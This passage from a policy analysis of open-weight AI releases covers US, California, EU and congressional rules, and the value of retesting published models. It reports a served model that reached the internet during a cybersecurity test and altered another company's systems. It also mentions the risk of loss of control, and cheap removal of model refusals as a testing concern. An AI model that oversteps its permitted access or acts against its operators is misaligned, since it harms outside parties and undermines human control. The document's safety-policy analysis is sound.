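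A developer that moves a model to the red zone after publishing it can no longer suspend the release. The framework then shifts to what Tse and colleagues call ecosystem-level responses. Hosting sites and companies that run models for customers become the main points of control, because they can check who their customers are and watch for misuse. Tools that trace a derivative to its original can help them find related copies. Companies that adapt or deploy the model need their own safety procedures, since the developer's don't come with the weights.

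The framework doesn't say who should declare that a published model has become unacceptable, or how quickly a host should respond. Tse and colleagues accept that nobody has settled who is responsible when people modify open weights for harm. Z.AI can commit to testing and delaying its own models, but it can't bind Hugging Face or a cloud company abroad. A developer could therefore follow the first half of the framework now, but the second half needs agreements that mostly don't exist.

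The framework also leaves out loss of control, in which an AI system acts against the wishes of the people running it. Tse and colleagues found no substantial evidence that publishing weights makes this danger worse, but once the weights are published, the developer can't switch off a misbehaving copy.

### The US review that leaves out open weights

In August 2026, the White House completed a voluntary framework for reviewing advanced models before release. Axios' *Scoop* (2026), which relied on unnamed people briefed on White House meetings, reported that the framework defines a covered model as closed-source, with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. It excludes open models and states that nothing in it should restrict them after release. The government has 30 days to review a covered model. During that time, the company limits its employees' access, keeps the model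 in a high-security environment and logs who uses it.

The exact scope of the exemption is uncertain. *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) described it as covering open models from US companies, while Axios reported no such limit. The White House had not published the framework by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still listed the choice of models as unknown to outsiders, and called the arrangement a de facto licensing system.

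If the reports are right, the government checks models that a provider can withdraw but not open-weight models. One would expect the opposite, because nobody can withdraw published weights. A developer could also avoid the 30-day review by publishing its weights. Few companies would give away a leading model to save a month, but a company that already planned to publish would have one less reason to wait.

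In *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, MacCarthy (2026) describes how Meta's served model Muse Spark 1.1 reached the internet during a cybersecurity test because of a contractor's mistake and altered another company's systems. Meta disclosed this on 5 August, weeks after it had opened the model to the public. It plans to publish the weights of the next version, Muse Spark 1.2, and MacCarthy sees no sense in exempting that version from tests its predecessor would face. He attributes the exemption partly to a campaign by Nvidia and a group of smaller technology companies to prevent a ban on Chinese open models. He also opposes a ban, but thinks the campaign "overshot its mark" by winning an exemption from safety checks as well.

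In worst-case testing, testers remove an open-weight model's refusals themselves and measure what it can then do, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. People who defend the exclusion argue that testing such models is pointless because a malicious user will remove the safeguards anyway. That is a sound objection to testing the safeguards, but not to worst-case testing, which measures what the weights make possible without them. MacCarthy gives a weaker reply to the objection, that people can also strip safeguards from served models by fine-tuning or distilling them. A provider can watch for such attempts and stop many of them.

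The exclusion doesn't stop US agencies from testing open-weight models in other ways. CAISI had examined Kimi K3 in July, before Moonshot published the weights. But CAISI had no agreed period for its work and couldn't make Moonshot wait.

### What California and the EU count as a release

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, with the strictest requirements for those with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger developers must publish a safety framework, follow it, and report on their assessments of catastrophic risk when they release a model. California doesn't choose the tests or approve releases, so whether anyone tests the worst case depends on the company's own framework.

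California's rules for frontier models do not exempt open-weight models, but many fall below the training-compute threshold. gpt-oss-120b, the open-weight model with the most thorough published worst-case test, would not count as a frontier model. Training it would have taken less than 2 × 10²⁵ operations, a fifth of the threshold, even if every processor had run at full speed throughout.

California's law defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software, which covers both publishing weights and opening an API. A developer must publish its report before or when it deploys a new model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. If it opens an API on 1 March and publishes the same weights on 15 March, the law, read literally, requires a report for the API but nothing new for the weights, because the model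 is neither new nor modified. The law leaves it to each large developer to explain what it counts as a substantial modification.

The EU AI Act has a similar gap. Its duties begin when a provider places a model on the market, defined as first making it available in the EU, whether through an API or as a download. Regulators might well expect a new assessment when a company moves from an API to a download, but neither law's definition treats the irreversible release of weights as a separate step. Tse and colleagues' trigger for a change in release mode would fit into both laws.

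#### Open models with systemic risk

The EU AI Act treats a model as posing systemic risk if it has especially powerful capabilities, and presumes that it does if training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) explains that models under a free and open-source licence are exempt from some of the Act's documentation duties unless they pose systemic risk. The final Code, which has since replaced that draft, keeps this distinction. According to Tse and colleagues, it requires providers of open models with systemic risk to evaluate them, run adversarial tests, track and report serious incidents, and maintain cybersecurity.

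The final Code comes closer to worst-case testing than California's law does. Under the Code, companies should match the effort that realistic misusers could make, which can include fine-tuning, and should consider their release plans when judging their safeguards. Some other duties fit open weights poorly. Protecting the weights from theft serves little purpose once the developer has published them. The Commission can also ask a provider to withdraw or recall a model, but for open weights this could end the official download without stopping people from using existing copies.

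#### When a modifier becomes responsible

Under the EU rules, someone who modifies a model becomes its provider if the changes significantly affect its generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's 2025 guidelines suggest a rough practical threshold, which is met when the modification uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original.

For gpt-oss-120b, a third of the original training compute would be 700,000 processor-hours, or about $1.4 million at $2 an hour. One tester removed nearly all of Kimi K2.5's refusals for less than $500. Almost everyone who strips safeguards from a model, and most people who teach one something dangerous, would therefore stay far below the threshold. The threshold is only indicative under the guidelines, so the Commission could still look at a cheap modification with large effects. But it would first need evidence of those effects,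 and the modifier has no duty to collect any.

#### Incidents that nobody reports

California and the EU both rely on incident reports after release, which work less well for open weights. A company that serves its model may find the requests behind an attack in its records, but an open-weight developer may never learn that the attacker used its model. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* reports that the state laws define a critical safety incident largely in terms of actual harm, such as death, injury or loss of property. A test showing that a published model has become more dangerous might therefore not count as an incident, since nobody has yet suffered harm. An early federal draft dropped the requirement of actual harm, which would make such a result easier to include.

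### The bills before Congress

Three proposals for regulating frontier AI were before Congress in early December 2026. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

- The *SAFE AI Act*, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal or external use. Models would have to meet government standards.
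- The *MONITOR Act* would require approval before a company releases an advanced model, with independent organisations doing the testing.
- The *FRONTIER Act* would also rely on independent organisations but would set no binding federal safety standards.

The power to block a release matters most when the release can't be undone, but neither Hashim and colleagues' comparison nor the sponsors' announcement of the SAFE AI Act mentions open weights. Whether publishing weights requires passing a separate gate will depend largely on how the final texts define deployment. If Congress adopts California's definition, a developer could pass the gate for its API and then publish the weights without facing another.

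Under the SAFE AI Act, models would be tested before a company uses them internally. This could help if a model were stolen, because the government would already know what the thief had taken. The outline in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from Congresswoman Sara Jacobs's office, also includes emergency authority to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger. Like the Fable 5 directive, an order under this authority could end all use of a served model, but it could do the same for an open-weight model only if it came before publication.

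Hashim and colleagues see the timetable as the bill's biggest problem. The emergency powers would take effect almost at once, but most other measures would take 18 months. Between June and November 2026, Z.AI and Moonshot published four leading open-weight models. At that pace, about a dozen more would come out before the tests became compulsory, and a later law couldn't recall any of them.

The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) criticised a proposal that would require CAISI to evaluate models before release but not let it block them, and would allow developers to go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. Whether testing was finished before release would then depend on CAISI's staffing. This may be tolerable for a served model, because CAISI can finish the test later and the provider can act on the result. Open weights can't be recalled after release, even if a late test finds a problem.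 A law could address this by letting a late evaluation delay the release of the weights but not API access.

Exemptions for small companies also work differently for open weights. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the federal draft covered only developers with revenue above $50 million. *Congress moves at tech pace* traces the first version of the FRONTIER Act to that draft. Such a limit spares start-ups a costly procedure, but it would also exempt a small company that heavily retrains somebody else's open-weight model and publishes the result.

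### How strict should the gate be?

In Anthropic's July 2026 statement, Dario Amodei called for mandatory tests for cyber, biological and alignment risks in all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. Less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*, reports that OpenAI similarly asked for independent assessment, incident reporting and evaluation gates before deployment.

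Treating open and served models alike can mean giving both the same test as released or holding both to the same limit on expected harm. Using the same test gives the open-weight model credit for safeguards that its users can remove. Under the same harm limit, the open-weight model needs a harder test and probably a lower threshold. Amodei doesn't specify in his statement which he means, although he accepts that open weights may carry more risk.

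Critics suspect a commercial motive. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, was among those who warned of regulatory capture, in which large companies use safety rules to keep out competitors. Exempting weaker models would partly address this concern. But other critics think Anthropic's proposals are too weak. In October, Politico published a leaked bill that the company had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thought the bill might even make it harder to stop the release of a dangerous model.

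The companies behind the July open letter on open weights, which Microsoft (2026) published, concede that developers can't control weights after release and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. They oppose prohibition because defenders need comparable models. That argument doesn't rule out testing before publication, provided that the test can result in approval for release.

Dries Buytaert's test for blocking a release is the hardest to meet. The release must make catastrophic harm much easier, and blocking it must reduce the danger. In *Responsibility follows control*, he limits "catastrophic" to mass-casualty or similarly systemic harm, which excludes ordinary fraud and abuse. He once thought software needed something like the US drug regulator, but now prefers the way governments regulate cars, with separate rules for manufacturers, drivers and bars that serve alcohol.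 For AI, he would make developers responsible for testing and release decisions, hosting sites for the origin and integrity of files, product builders for permissions, and users for deliberate misuse.

This division suits ordinary harms well. For catastrophic ones, both parts of his test become harder to meet as more developers publish weights. The first part has the "boiling frog" weakness of any rule based on marginal risk, in which small increases can add up to a large one. The second becomes harder to meet because each new source of weights makes a single ban less useful. A government would need to judge a series of releases together or agree on a limit with other governments.

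The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes giving US companies an antitrust safe harbor in exchange for regular open-weight releases, with each model first passing an independent risk evaluation. Companies want this legal protection so they can cooperate against security threats and distillation without breaking competition law. The regular releases would let developers plan around American models instead of relying on Chinese ones.

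A release schedule gives outside testers time to prepare, which the bodies that examined Kimi K3 lacked. It also puts pressure on testers, because a company that withholds a model might lose its protection from antitrust law. The arrangement would be safer if a failed evaluation were a valid reason to skip a release. It would be safer still if companies released models they had already served for about a year, because by then they would know more about how people misuse them.

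### A gate in one country

The leading open-weight models come from China. A US law could stop an American company from publishing its weights, but Z.AI could publish a similar model the next week, and Americans could download it. On this view, a national gate burdens domestic developers without protecting anyone.

MacCarthy answers that most people get weights from a site such as Hugging Face or run models on servers from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, all of which a US ban could reach. Such a ban would push dangerous models underground and make them unattractive to ordinary companies. He compares this with gun laws, which reduce harm even though some criminals still obtain guns. The comparison suits widespread harms such as fraud better than a biological attack, which might need only one copy of a model. Amodei discusses a narrower measure, a ban on US businesses using Chinese models. He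 thinks it would do nothing about misuse, because the people who would carry out an attack are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses.

A domestic gate can still buy time. Its value depends on how long it would take for someone abroad to publish an equally dangerous model:

time gained = date of the first equivalent release elsewhere − date of the release that the gate stopped

If a US company planned to publish one of the best models now available only through a hosted service, the model's lead over public models might be four to seven months, based on AISI's estimate for cyber abilities. If an equivalent model is already public, the gate has no benefit. A national gate is therefore most useful in the country whose developers are ahead, currently the United States.

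Governments can also regulate foreign developers that enter their markets. The EU AI Act applies to any provider that places a model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. MacCarthy wants the United States to make market access conditional on safety testing for all models. Z.AI and Moonshot sell access to their models, so they could lose revenue if shut out of a market. A developer that only gives its weights away would have less reason to comply.

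MacCarthy and Amodei both think that an effective gate would eventually need China's cooperation. MacCarthy notes that the two governments already work together against child abuse networks and online scams. Amodei thinks limited cooperation on biological weapons may be possible because it is in China's interest too. The framework from Concordia AI and Z.AI offers some support for this, since in it a leading Chinese developer accepts that some weights should stay unpublished. China's national cybersecurity standards committee has also called for model providers and open-source communities to share rules on risk disclosure and prohibited uses, though neither document forces anyone to hold a model back.

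### What testing can do after publication

None of the regimes in the table clearly requires a developer to retest a published model when outsiders find ways to improve it. The EU comes closest, since it expects providers to assess systemic risk throughout a model's life. A new test can still be useful when nobody can recall the weights, because other people can act on the result.

Open weights are also unusually easy to retest. The file doesn't change, and outside testers don't need the developer's permission or have to work around its filters. AISI paid about $46 for one run of GLM-5.2 on a simulated network, so ten runs with a new scaffold would cost less than $500, excluding staff time. A government institute could repeat its main tests on the most popular models every few months, or sooner if someone released a much better scaffold or derivative.

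#### Warning defenders

If a retest shows that a year-old model can now break into a common type of router, the manufacturer can fix the flaw, and companies can replace or disconnect the routers they can't update. Epoch AI's experiment with GLM-5.3 and Firefox provided a similar warning by showing that browser users have less time to install updates than they may have thought.

A public warning also tells attackers what to try. Software projects have long dealt with this problem. Drupal's security team, Buytaert writes, keeps a reported flaw private while it prepares a fix, then publishes an advisory and tells site owners to upgrade. AI testers could do the same for software flaws. In biology there may be no fix to wait for, so testers would probably have to give the details to governments and companies that make DNA, and publish only a general statement.

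A retest can also show that an older model no longer breaks into systems with current updates, so defenders can focus on newer models.

#### Removing hosted derivatives

Hosting sites can't test every modified model, but a retest of the original can show which kinds of modification matter. If removing the refusals adds little but training on certain hacking exercises adds a lot, a site can concentrate on derivatives trained that way. It can use provenance tools to find related copies, and cloud companies can refuse to run them. Tse and colleagues warn that people can defeat such tools with some effort, and that use restrictions often disappear when somebody uploads a derivative.

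#### Informing the next release

A developer that publishes weights has to guess how much outsiders will add to the model. By retesting older models, it can find out how good its guesses were:

shortfall = best later score − (score at the gate + safety margin)

GLM-5.3 scored 30 points higher on ExploitBench than GLM-5.2, so a developer that had allowed a margin of 10 points would have fallen short by 20. Most outsiders would probably have added less than Z.AI did, but a few dozen such measurements would give developers a much better basis for choosing a margin than they have now and show which abilities grow most after release. Developers could then set wider margins for those abilities, filter more of the relevant training data, or decide against publishing the next model.
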